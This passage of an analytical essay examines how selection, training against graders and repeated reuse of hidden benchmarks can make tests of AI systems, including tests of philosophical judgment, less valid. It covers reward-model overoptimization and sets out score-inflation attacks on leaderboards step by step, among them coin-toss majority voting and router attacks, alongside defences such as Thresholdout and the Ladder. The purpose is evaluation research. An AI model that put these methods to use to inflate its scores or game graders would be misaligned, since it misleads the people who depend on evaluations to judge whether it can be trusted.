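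Training a hundred frontier systems and discarding 82 of them would cost too much, so suppose that the developers can afford only one attempt. If they will release whatever they get, holding the test out gives them a good system 10% of the time, while the third row's training gives them one 20% of the time. But suppose they will release only a system that passes. With the test held out, they release a good system 9% of the time, a bad one 9% of the time, and nothing otherwise. With the third row's training, if 96% of good systems and 64% of bad ones now pass, they release a good system 19% of the time and a bad one 51% of the time. A government that would be much worse off with a bad adviser than with none should then prefer holding the test out.

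*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes that developers with several tests train on some and keep the rest for evaluation. Suppose there are two tests like MacDermott's with independent errors, and that training on one raises the base rate of good systems to 20% but makes that test worthless. The other test still has a likelihood ratio of 9, so a system that passes it is good 69% of the time, and developers need about four attempts to get a passing system. If they hold out both tests and require a pass on each, 90% of passing systems are good, but getting one takes about eleven attempts. The essay adds that the split works only to the extent that the two sets of tests fail in different cases. If a bad system that has learned to pass one test can also pass the other, holding the other out achieves little.

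### Taking the highest scorer

MacDermott admits that developers don't usually behave like Alice. They want the highest score they can get rather than just a pass, and they use earlier scores to decide what to try next, which can make the test less valid over many rounds. He thinks the process is still much closer to random search than to training. The effect of a single round, in which developers build several systems and keep the best, is fairly easy to calculate.

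Suppose test scores and true quality both follow bell curves across the candidates, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. A system's expected quality is then 0.6 times its score.

| Number of candidates | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality | Chance that the winner is in the top tenth for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 34% |
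| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 79% |

As in Manheim and Garrabrant's example, luck inflates the winner's score, here by about 0.6 with ten candidates and 1.3 with a thousand. The winner's quality also rises with the number of candidates, because beating more rivals takes ability as well as luck, but going from a hundred candidates to a thousand adds only 0.44.

Taking a score of 3.24 as a quality of 3.24 overestimates the system, but multiplying the score by 0.6 gives an estimate that is right on average. A system that scores 3.24 has the same expected quality whether it beat 999 others or was the only one built, because the developers chose it by score alone. MacDermott makes the same point in a different setting, and both arguments require the candidates to be independent draws from a population with a known average quality.

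Researchers often describe the strength of selection by how far it shifts the range of likely outcomes. They use the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as outcomes that used to be rare become common. Let u be the share of the original population that a candidate outscores. A candidate at rank u becomes n × u^(n−1) times as likely to be chosen when it has to be the best of n. Averaging the natural logarithm of that number over the winners gives

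log n − (n−1)/n

which comes to 1.4 for ten candidates, 3.6 for a hundred and 5.9 for a thousand. The unit is the *nat*, the natural-logarithm version of the bit. Many researchers had treated this formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper limit. They give the example of a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. The best of n is bad only if all n are, so selection quickly makes the good answer almost certain and can then do nothing more. The true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without end.

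With a pass-or-fail test, discarding systems that fail until one passes shifts the outcome by the logarithm of 1 divided by the pass rate, however many attempts it takes. In MacDermott's example, the pass rate is 18%, so the shift is log(1/0.18), or 1.7 nats, about as much as choosing the best of fourteen systems.

### What happened when researchers selected harder

In the bell-curve model, more selection always helps. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI tested whether this holds in practice. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large automatic grader in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller graders to imitate it, using up to 90,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. Then they had a language model write many answers to each prompt, picked the one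 a small grader scored highest, and checked the large grader's score for that answer.

The true score rose at first and then fell. Its gain closely followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the divergence and α and β depend on the grader. On this curve, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

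In this experiment, choosing among finished answers was enough to make the result worse, even though no system learned anything from the grader. The second premise can therefore fail without any training. The three researchers point out that luck that follows a bell curve can't explain the fall, because under that model true quality always rises with the score. Their explanation, which is the extremal form of Goodhart's law, is that the highest-scoring answers were so unlike anything the small grader had learned from that its scores no longer measured quality well.

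They also trained the language model on the small grader's scores, and the true score again rose and then fell. At equal proxy scores, selection and training gave fairly similar true scores, though training did somewhat worse at first and reached a higher peak. This is some evidence against MacDermott's view that selecting and training differ in kind, because training on an imperfect measure produced real improvement before it did harm. The methods differed more clearly in how far they could move behaviour from the original model's. Under selection, this divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so choosing among 60,000 answers produced about 10 nats. Under training, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Even so, Gao and colleagues warn against comparing methods by divergence alone, because a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter a system's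 behaviour.

Later work has found similar patterns with other methods and larger models. The curve that fits training also fits the results in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), where researchers trained models directly on people's preferences without a separate grader. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much selection a grader can support. The model they used as a stand-in for the truth had 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), compared with 6 billion in the OpenAI experiment. They trained smaller graders on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 answers per prompt.

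Aouad and colleagues prove, for a simplified model with bell-curve quality, that the gain can't exceed a limit proportional to

√min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}

where K is the divergence, M is the number of comparisons behind the grader, and p is the share of them that bear on the question at hand. Selecting harder raises K, but once K passes the second term the limit stops rising. After that, only a better-informed grader can help. In their experiments, the best true score that each grader achieved grew roughly with the square root of log M, as the theory suggests. For the smallest graders, plain log M fitted almost equally well, so the exact form of the curve is less certain than the fact that the gains come slowly.

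All these studies used an automatic grader in place of the truth, and none tested philosophical judgment. The researchers also chose among thousands of answers from a single model, whereas a government or a developer might choose among ten complete systems, which amounts to at most 1.4 nats. If the OpenAI curve is any guide, selection that weak will usually fall on the rising part, unless the test is very poor. A developer selects much harder if it also has the chosen system write a thousand answers to each question and releases the ones that an automatic grader scores highest.

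### When a few errors are enormous

The bell-curve model makes huge errors extremely rare. Suppose instead that one system in a thousand, regardless of its quality, triggers a fault in the scoring and gets a higher score than any normal system could. With ten candidates this hardly matters, because the winner's expected quality is 0.91, compared with 0.92 without the fault. With a hundred, it is 1.36 instead of 1.50. With a thousand, there is a 63% chance that at least one candidate triggers the fault and wins, and the winner's expected quality falls to about 0.7, lower than with only ten candidates.

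In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model a score as true quality plus an independent error. They prove that the effect of demanding higher and higher scores depends on the error's *tail*, that is, how quickly very large errors become rare. If the error follows a bell curve, large errors become rare so fast that a very high score needs some real quality as well, and expected quality rises without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper limit. If the tail is sufficiently *heavy*, a very high score is more likely to come from one enormous error than from good quality, and expected quality falls back to the population average.

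A small divergence also doesn't guarantee safety when errors in the score are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues show that a system can then achieve an arbitrarily high average score, with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero, by very occasionally giving an answer whose score is far too high.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the two graders they examined. The scores of 16,000 answers from a language model looked roughly like a bell curve, and a search for word sequences with extreme scores found none large enough to cause the problem. That makes the fall in the OpenAI experiment harder to explain. They suspect that the errors there were not independent of quality, and they show that a test can be right on average at every level of quality and still mislead. Suppose a test measures very good and very bad systems exactly, but gives widely varying scores to those within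 one standard deviation of average quality. Nearly all the highest scorers will then come from that middle group, because a mediocre system with a lucky score outscores an excellent one. However high the developers set the passing score, the expected quality of the systems that pass will not rise more than one standard deviation above the average.

Philosophical tests could easily have errors like these. Graders may recognise excellent reasoning and obvious nonsense, but give a fluent answer with little substance anything from a low mark to a very high one. A developer who picks the top scorer out of a thousand systems would then probably get one whose fluent but weak answers were marked too high.

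A pass mark helps with rare faults because it doesn't reward an enormous error any more than a modest success. In the scoring-fault example, suppose the developers set the mark so that the top tenth of normal systems pass, and they keep the first system that passes. Only about 1% of passing systems will have triggered the fault, and the expected quality is about 1.04. That is below the 1.36 from choosing the best of a hundred, but well above the 0.7 from choosing the best of a thousand, and it takes only about ten attempts. So Alice's policy of stopping at the first good translation may sometimes be better than what developers actually do.

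### Tests that decide nothing

Developers could avoid selection pressure altogether by letting no decision depend on the test result. They would build one system, record its score and release it whatever the score was. With a single candidate, the divergence is zero, and the developers could not have picked a system because it got a lucky score.

If nothing depended on the result, the test would protect no one. In MacDermott's example, the government would get a good adviser 10% of the time, the same as with no test. It would know more about its adviser and might take the advice less seriously after a failure, but then something would depend on the result. To get from 10% to 50%, the developers have to be willing to discard the 82% of systems that fail.

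## How fast repeated use can wear out a hidden test

Developers usually test a system, change it in response to the score and test it again, and they might use a hidden test of philosophical reasoning this way for years. The third premise is that this repeated use does not undo the test's validity. That premise can fail even if no developer ever reads a question, because each score reveals a little about the answers. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that once a team changes its model in response to a score on hidden data, the model is no longer independent of that data, so the usual guarantees about such scores, which assume independence, no longer apply.

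This section is only about the gap between a system's score on a test and its *long-run score*, the average it would get over an unlimited supply of similar questions. The two differ a little because a test has a limited number of questions. A long-run score may be a poor guide to judgment, but if repeated use of the test pulls reported scores away from long-run ones, people lose even that guide.

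### Systems chosen before anyone sees a score

Suppose developers bring k finished systems to a test with n independent questions, each marked right or wrong. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the chance that one system's score misses its long-run score by more than ε to 2exp(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of the k systems misses by that much is at most k times as large. If people are willing to accept a chance δ of such a miss, they can set 2k·exp(−2ε²n) equal to δ and solve for ε:

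ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) starts from this bound. DTBench, the decision theory test, has 407 questions. For a hundred systems and 95% confidence, the bound is the square root of ln(4,000)/814, or about 0.101. So all hundred scores are probably within about 10 percentage points of their long-run values.

The margin would be 6.7 points for one system and 12.6 points for ten thousand. It grows this slowly because it depends on the logarithm of k, the number of systems. The margin is also inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

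### Building on earlier scores

The bound fails once developers use some scores to design the next system. Blum and Hardt show this with an attack that requires no skill. The example below applies it to 407 yes-or-no questions.

1. Toss a coin for every question to produce a set of answers, do this a hundred times, and submit all hundred sets.
2. Throw away the sets that scored below 50%. Most sets land within two or three points of 50%, and the fifty or so that remain average about 52%.
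3. Answer each question the way most of the remaining sets answer it, and submit the result.

This last set will get about 61%. Each of the fifty sets is right slightly more often than wrong, and they make their mistakes on different questions, so a majority vote combines their small advantages into a larger one. The attacker could raise the score to about 65% by also reversing the answers in the discarded, low-scoring sets and counting those votes. On new questions the score would be 50%, since every answer came from a coin flip.

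The gain from this attack grows roughly with √(k/n) until the score is close to perfect. The table compares this gain with the margin for systems fixed in advance, again for 407 questions and 95% confidence.

| Number of earlier scores | Margin for systems fixed in advance | Average gain from combining coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.6 points | 4 points |
| 100 | 10.1 points | 11 points |
| 400 | 10.9 points | 21 points |
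| 1,000 | 11.4 points | 31 points |

People can also wear out a hidden test by accident. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden ones. Each example had 10,000 measurements and a yes-or-no label. The analyst picked measurements that correlated with the label in the training set, kept only those that correlated in the same direction in the hidden set, and combined the 500 strongest to predict the label. The labels were random, so no method could beat 50% on new examples, but this one scored over 63% on both sets. The hidden score was worthless because the analyst had already used the hidden examples to choose the measurements, a step that looks like a sensible precaution.

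A developer does much the same by trying a hundred changes to training, keeping the ones after which the hidden philosophy score went up, and combining them. Some of these changes may really help, but others will have been kept because of luck.

A few points of inflation can make a test much less valid. Suppose the pass mark is 80%, and that trustworthy systems score 85% in the long run and untrustworthy ones 75%. On 407 fresh questions, nearly all the trustworthy systems pass and only about 1% of the untrustworthy ones do, so the likelihood ratio is about 100. If repeated use adds 5 points to the untrustworthy systems' scores, half of them pass, and the ratio falls to 2.

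### Telling developers less

One remedy is to forbid developers from adapting their systems to test results. Google Research compares this to pre-registration, where researchers commit to a plan before they see any data. The ban would restore the bound for systems fixed in advance, but developers could then learn nothing from a failure.

The developers could also limit what they learn from the test. Alice's policy in MacDermott's example, keeping the first candidate that passes, is fairly safe here if the developers hear only "pass" or "fail". Every result before the first pass is "fail", so the results don't influence which system they build next, and they could have written down the whole sequence beforehand. The margin for a hundred systems is still about 10 points.

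If developers keep testing after a pass, the passes could fall at different places in the sequence, and each arrangement might lead them to build different systems. Dwork and colleagues prove that, in situations like this, the risk of a misleading score grows in proportion to the number of possible histories of passes and failures. A hundred tests with at most three passes allow about 167,000 histories, which raises the margin to about 16 points.

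Developers usually want a number rather than just a pass or fail. Dwork and colleagues designed the *reusable holdout* to give them one while revealing very little about the hidden questions. Their main version, Thresholdout, uses a training set that developers can study freely and a hidden set of the same kind.

1. The examiners choose a tolerance, such as 4 points, and a budget, which is the number of times they are willing to reveal a discrepancy.
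2. For each new system, they work out its score on the training set and its score on the hidden set.
3. They check whether the two scores differ by more than the tolerance, after adding some random noise to the comparison.
4. If the scores agree, the examiners report the training score, which the developers already know.
5. If the scores disagree, the examiners report the hidden score with more random noise added, and take one off the budget.
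6. When the budget runs out, they stop answering.

When a system's training score holds up, the developers therefore learn only that the two scores agree. The noise comes from *differential privacy*, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without exposing any one member. Here the hidden questions take the place of the group's members. Replacing one question with another would hardly change the probability of any report, so the developers can't learn enough from the reports to fit their systems to those particular questions.

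With this method, the number of systems that examiners can check grows exponentially with the number of hidden questions. But *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative, points out that the number of those systems that overfit the training set can grow only with roughly the square of the number of hidden questions. When Dwork and colleagues reran their simulation with a tolerance of 4 points, the overfitting to the hidden set essentially disappeared. The protection didn't prevent real discoveries either, since the analyst still found a good classifier in a second simulation where 20 of the measurements did carry some information about the label.

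This would be hard to use for a test of philosophical judgment, because the guarantee requires far more questions than anyone is likely to write. Under the formula in Dwork and colleagues' theorem, keeping a hundred reports within 10 points of the truth takes about 1.4 million hidden questions, even with a budget of one. They don't intend the formula's settings for practical use, and their simulation did well with looser settings and 10,000 hidden examples, but that is still far more than 407. A less serious problem is that a held-out proxy gives no training signal, so there may be no training score to compare with the hidden one. The proof works with any preliminary estimate in place of the training score, so the examiners could get one by releasing practice questions for developers to test on but not train on.

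### Reporting only clear records

Blum and Hardt's *Ladder* is meant for machine learning competitions, such as those on the website Kaggle, where teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their rank on a public leaderboard. It takes advantage of the fact that the organisers only need to know the best score so far, not an accurate score for every submission.

1. The examiners choose a step, say 2 points.
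2. They compare each new system's score with the best score they have reported so far.
3. If the new score is higher by more than the step, they report it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
4. If it isn't, they repeat the old record and reveal nothing else about the new system.

With a step of 2 points, there can be only about fifty records between 0 and 100%, however many systems the developers submit. Between records, developers hear nothing new. This keeps the number of possible histories small enough for Blum and Hardt to prove that the error in the best reported score is at most proportional to

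(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

The error again depends on the number of systems only through its logarithm. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) added noise to the Ladder, so that the error shrinks faster as the number of questions n grows, at about n^(−2/5) instead of n^(−1/3).

The Ladder works well against the coin-tossing attack because random answers seldom set records. If a thousand people submit coin-toss answers in turn, only about seven will beat everyone before them, and a majority vote among seven gains little. Blum and Hardt tried the attack on 4,000 hidden labels. When they released each score to five decimal places, as Kaggle did, the reported score soon rose far above what the final answers would get on fresh data. With the Ladder, the score was inflated no more than one would expect from picking the luckiest of the same number of random submissions. They used a version that sets its own step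 by requiring each record to beat the last by at least one standard error, which measures how much the difference between two scores varies by chance. When they ran it on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle photography contest, the rankings hardly changed, so the organisers would have lost little by using it.

For a small test, the Ladder's proven protection is much weaker than its performance in these trials. Blum and Hardt's argument, applied to 407 questions and a hundred systems, gives a margin of roughly 45 points, which is too wide to be useful. That margin covers the worst possible strategy, and the coin-tossing attack would do far less harm.

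Developers can also get around the Ladder by using several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. If ten teams at a company each have their own account and share their results, the examiners may need ten times as many questions as they would for one team.

Blum and Hardt also use the Ladder to explain why repeated testing sometimes does little harm, even without precautions. Researchers who act only when a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect applying the Ladder. This is a leading explanation for the evidence that real benchmarks wear out slowly.

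### Many ways to be the best

Allouah and Duchi argue in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (September 2026) that this explanation depends on everyone agreeing what counts as best. Their paper deals with tests that measure several things at once. Users may care about different parts of a test, so they may rank the same systems differently.

Suppose a test gives separate marks for evaluating arguments and for consistency. System A gets 90% for arguments and 10% for consistency, B gets 60% for both, and C gets 10% for arguments and 90% for consistency. (The numbers come from an example by Allouah and Duchi.) For a user who weights the two equally, B is best with 60%, while A and C each average 50%. For a user who cares only about consistency, C is best. To serve both users, the examiners have to report a result for each system, even though C's average is no higher than A's.

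How much the examiners reveal depends on how often a new system can become the best under somebody's weighting of the criteria. Allouah and Duchi define the *frontier capacity* as the length of the longest possible sequence of systems in which each new one beats all the earlier ones by a fixed margin under some permitted weighting. With one score and a margin of 2 points, this capacity is about fifty, as in the Ladder. If users can weight the criteria however they like, it can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. In a simulation with 36 criteria, Allouah and Duchi constructed 4,096 sets of marks, each beating all the earlier ones under its own weighting.

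An attacker can exploit such a sequence by submitting systems whose marks follow it and asking about each one using the weighting that makes it the best. Luck on the hidden questions shifts the scores too little to change which system wins, so the "best score so far" is always the new system's own score. The attacker therefore learns how lucky each system was, despite the rule of reporting only the best score.

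The attacker can still estimate a hidden score when the test reports only the winner. They can submit two systems with the same basic marks, one with an unknown amount of luck and the other with a known score. The result shows whether the unknown score is above or below the known one, and a few more comparisons narrow it down.

Allouah and Duchi then work out how many questions a test needs to keep the best reported score accurate for k systems and every weighting, against the worst possible strategy. They hold the required accuracy and confidence fixed.

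| Number of criteria | How the number of questions needed grows |
|---|---|
| Any fixed number | In proportion to log k |
| In between | Exponentially with the number of criteria, until it reaches the level below |
| At least a constant times log k | In proportion to √k |

The last row is for reporting an accurate score for every system, not just the best, when each system can depend on all the earlier results. So with enough criteria, the Ladder loses its advantage. The difference becomes large over many tests, since going from ten thousand systems to a million multiplies √k by 10 but log k by only 1.5. Because log k grows slowly, the number of criteria at which the advantage disappears isn't much higher for a million systems than for ten thousand.

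Allouah and Duchi also extend the Ladder to several criteria. Their *Frontier Ladder* keeps a new system's marks only if, under at least one permitted weighting, they beat all the marks kept so far by a clear margin. It adds noise to that decision and to the marks it keeps. It comes close to the best any method can achieve, but it still depends on the frontier capacity, so it doesn't avoid the exponential growth. Restricting the weightings helps more. If users can compare systems on only one criterion at a time, the capacity grows in proportion to the number of criteria.

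### A trial on four language-model benchmarks

The theorem doesn't specify the constants, so it doesn't show whether five or ten criteria are enough to cause trouble in practice. Allouah and Duchi tested this on saved results from four collections of language-model tests: HELM Capabilities (5 criteria), LiveBench (6), HELM Lite (10) and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard (6).

For each collection, they chose two existing models that tended to do well on different questions. They then created thousands of *routers*, each of which randomly picked one of the two models to answer each question. On average, a router scores no better than the midpoint between its two models, but some score higher because they happen to send more questions to the model that answers them correctly. Finally, they built a router that took a majority vote among the lucky ones, as in the coin-tossing attack.

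With single-score feedback, the examiners showed the attacker a router's overall score only if it set a new record. With multi-criteria feedback, they showed its score on each criterion unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all of them and better on at least one. The attacker submitted 2,048 routers to LiveBench and 32,768 to each of the other collections. Allouah and Duchi ran 250 trials per collection, and in each trial they randomly split the questions into a set the attacker could use repeatedly and a set that nobody used until the end.

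They measured the largest gap during each trial between the best published score and the best score on the unused questions. The table gives the gap that nine trials in ten stayed below and the share of *false winners*, meaning trials in which the final router beat all the genuine models on the reused questions but not on the unused ones.

| Collection | Gap, several criteria | Gap, single score | False winners, several criteria | False winners, single score |
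|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.36 points | 3.86 points | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 10.54 points | 7.22 points | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 4.62 points | 2.00 points | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.93 points | 3.48 points | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | 8.36 points | 4.14 points | 95.2% | 48.5% |

The final router never came first on the unused questions in any trial, so every first place it won on the reused questions was false. On HELM Capabilities, the multi-criteria attacker saw the marks of about 1,018 random routers in an average trial. The single-score attacker saw about two, but that was often enough to produce a false winner. Giving only a single score reduces the risk of a false winner, but the rate still ranged from almost zero on HELM Lite to three trials in four on LiveBench.

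Allouah and Duchi then had the examiners reveal a new result only if it was better by a clear margin. On HELM Capabilities, a margin of half a point cut false winners to 66.8% with several criteria and to 8.4% with a single score. Larger margins cut them further, but eventually the examiners also withheld real improvements, and the published scores became less accurate again.

Ordinary developers may behave very differently from this attacker. They don't submit thousands of random routers, and they have a reason for most of their changes. Allouah and Duchi claim only that the weakness exists and leave open how often it affects normal development. They suggest that finding out would require tracing which comparisons influenced later models and checking whether the gains persist on fresh questions. Their results make the earlier, reassuring experience with single-score leaderboards less relevant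 to tests with several scores.

### Small tests with several scores

Tests of philosophical judgment have both features that make repeated use risky. They are small because experts have to write or check every item. They also tend to measure several abilities, because a good adviser needs more than one, and people can reasonably disagree about how much each matters. One government might mainly want an adviser that doesn't contradict itself, and another might want one that notices objections its officials have missed.

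If examiners published a system's result on each of LMCA's seven scales and on the other two parts of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, developers would see nine numbers each time, which is within the range of Allouah and Duchi's experiment. Of their four collections, LiveBench is the closest in size to a philosophical test, with only 204 reused questions spread over six criteria. Its multi-criteria gap was more than 10 points, although the attacker had only a sixteenth as many submissions as on the other three.

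Breaking down the results also bases each score on fewer questions. If the examiners divide 407 questions equally among four topics and report each topic separately, the margin on the topic scores is about 22 points, compared with 10 for the overall score, even for a hundred systems fixed in advance. The formula may also be too optimistic for philosophy, because it assumes independent questions. Several critiques of the same position, for instance, may all depend on one idea, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated critiques.

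Examiners could reduce the danger by fixing the weights in advance and publishing only the combined score. Developers would then know less about what to fix, but a held-out proxy isn't meant to guide them. Users would also know less, so a government with unusual priorities could no longer find the system that suits it best. Allouah and Duchi suggest that this conflict may be hard to avoid, because a benchmark can become harder to reuse as it becomes useful for more decisions.

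The number of times developers look at the scores matters at least as much. In the coin-tossing example, ten earlier scores gave an average gain of 4 points, well within the margin of error. A developer who tests a few finished systems a year would take a long time to do the test much damage. But a developer who runs the hidden test automatically on every intermediate version, and adjusts the training whenever the score drops, could collect a thousand scores before releasing anything.

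## What repeated use has done to real tests

The coin-tossing attack shows how far a hidden test can mislead people when someone deliberately exploits it. Machine learning researchers have reused some ordinary tests for years without trying to exploit them, and several teams have checked how far the scores can still be trusted. They mostly found that reuse had done much less damage than the worst-case bounds allow.

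### Two image tests rebuilt from scratch

In the 2010s, researchers compared image-recognition programs mainly on two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 (ten categories) and ImageNet (a thousand). They often adjusted their programs to score better on the same photographs they used to report results. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each collection, taking photographs from the original sources and giving label checkers the original instructions. Every program did worse on the new photographs, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

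| Collection | Program | Old test | New test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best program | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | An older method (random features) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points |
| ImageNet | Best program | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, an early neural network | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |

The obvious suspect is reuse. To test this, Recht and colleagues divided the drop into three parts:

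old score − new score = (old score − L) + (L − L′) + (L′ − new score)

L is a program's long-run score on photographs like the old ones, and L′ is its long-run score on photographs like the new ones. Reuse can inflate only the part in the first brackets. The middle part is the shift in the data, or how much harder the new photographs are than the old ones. The last part is the luck of the new sample, which is at most about 1 point with 10,000 photographs.

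Recht and colleagues compared many programs to separate the effect of reuse from that of the shift. The later, better programs dropped least on the new test. If reuse were to blame, later programs should have dropped most, because their developers had more earlier scores to build on. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, and the rankings hardly changed.

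These figures are a little less impressive than they look, because strong programs' scores bunch together near 100% on an easy test and spread out on a harder one. A fairer comparison converts each percentage to the point on a bell curve with that share of the area to its left. On that scale, the two CIFAR-10 programs in the table are about 1.08 units apart on both tests. The better program therefore kept its lead without extending it, which is still evidence against reuse as the explanation.

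Recht and colleagues also found direct evidence that small choices about photographs can cause drops this large. They made three versions of the new ImageNet test, all with correct labels, that differed in how often paid workers had agreed that a photograph matched its label. In the version where workers accepted the average photograph 73% of the time, programs scored 11.8 points lower than on the old test. At 85% acceptance they scored 3.2 points lower, and at 93% they scored 2.1 points higher.

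*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later explained much of the ImageNet drop. Recht's team had tried to match the old test by choosing new photographs with similar acceptance rates, but had estimated each rate from only about ten workers. The new photographs came from an unfiltered pool in which most rates were lower, so a high estimate was probably too high, like the top score among a hundred systems. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 workers, the average acceptance rate was 85.2% for the old test and 80.7% for the new one. Correcting for this bias left only about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop unexplained.

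Reuse might account for some of those 3.6 points. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that it had inflated every program's score by about the same amount, which would have left the rankings unchanged.

### Competitions with a private test

Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner comparison. The organisers normally split the test questions at random into a public part, whose scores competitors see throughout the contest, and a private part, whose scores they see only at the end. Competitors answer all the questions without knowing which part each belongs to. The private part therefore works as a fresh test drawn from the same data as the public part.

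Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In most, the two rose together. Among the top tenth of submissions, which competitors had probably fitted most closely to the public questions, the public score was too high by about 1 point in one large contest and too low by about 1 point in another. *Kaggle Chronicles*, a 2025 review of Kaggle's first 15 years, also found that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variation.

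Some competitors do overfit. In a contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson in physics data, the team that led the public ranking had adjusted its program semi-automatically to raise its public score. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), it finished eighth in the private ranking, still a very good result among nearly 2,000 entrants. *MLE-bench* (2024), which enters AI systems in past Kaggle contests, uses the private rankings because its developers found that submissions sometimes overfit the public ones.

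Small tests did worse. Roelofs and colleagues examined 34 competitions scored by simple accuracy and found five with unusually large gaps. According to the paper's appendix, those five included three of the six competitions with fewer than 500 public questions, but only two of the 26 larger competitions whose size the researchers could find. In one of those two, the organisers had not divided the questions at random, and in the other, about 4,000 brain recordings came from just seven people, so the test was effectively tiny. The researchers suggest that a test should have at least 10,000 examples to withstand reuse.

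A large gap between public and private scores on a small test doesn't prove that reuse caused it. With 209 public and 209 private questions, as in one of these contests, luck in dividing the questions would typically produce a gap of about 4 points for a program that gets 80% right. The same division applies to every submission, so averaging over thousands of them doesn't remove that luck. In two of the small contests, the gap was narrower for the best submissions, which is not what one would expect if competitors had reached the top by tuning to the public questions.

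One contest received about 35,000 submissions and showed no sign of overfitting. The paper's main text lists 249,344 public examples for it, but the appendix lists only 696. If the appendix is right, this is the study's most encouraging evidence that a small test can be used heavily without overfitting.

### Tuning on the test itself

Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as how much each training step changes a model's internal numbers. Developers are supposed to choose them using a validation set. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measures how much a score rises when developers use the test set instead.

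1. They divided the data at random into training, validation and test sets.
2. They trained a program 30 times, each time with different, randomly chosen settings.
3. They picked the version with the best validation score, and separately the version with the best test score.
4. They took the difference between the two versions' test scores as the inflation.

The researchers repeated this 30 times for each of eight programs on each of five benchmarks, training 36,000 models in total. The table gives results for three of the benchmarks: MNIST-1D, a simplified test of digit recognition; CIFAR-10; and MRPC, a test of recognizing whether two sentences mean the same thing. "Run-to-run noise" is the standard deviation of a program's score across repeats of the procedure, each with a new division of the data and new random settings.

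| Benchmark | Average inflation, by program | Run-to-run noise, by program | Runs with no inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 0.72 to 1.56 points | 1.76 to 2.54 points | 41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08 to 0.18 points | 0.21 to 0.29 points | 48% |
| MRPC | 0.99 to 1.58 points | 1.21 to 1.41 points | 13% |

Every program showed some inflation, but for 20 of the 24 in the table it was smaller than the noise. In the runs with no inflation, both methods had nearly always picked the same version, because one group of settings was the best. The researchers also tried their chosen CIFAR-10 versions on the new test that Recht and colleagues had built, where the versions chosen by test score did not beat the others by more than noise could explain.

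Rankings barely changed either, with only two swaps across all five benchmarks, both between neighbours with almost equal scores. But this holds only if every developer tunes on the test. On MRPC, a program called DeBERTa came first with 86.2%, and RoBERTa came second with 86.0%. If only RoBERTa's developers had tuned on the test, it would have scored 87.1% and come first.

Score inflation can also make a pass mark less reliable even when rankings stay stable. In the earlier example with 407 questions and a pass mark of 80%, untrustworthy systems scored 75% in the long run and about 1% of them passed. Adding 1.5 points to their scores, about the most that Fregonara and colleagues found, would raise the share that passed to about 5% and lower the likelihood ratio from 100 to about 20. A ratio of 20 is still very good, so inflation of this size would be tolerable on a test that was otherwise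 this good.

The experiment leaves out much of what worries people about repeated use. The researchers chose settings at random, so no score influenced what they tried next, and they stopped each search at 30 versions. Real developers learn from each result, and many groups may share a test for years. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They tried one program with 100 versions and larger test sets and found much the same pattern, but that search was also random.

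### Research agents that learn from each score

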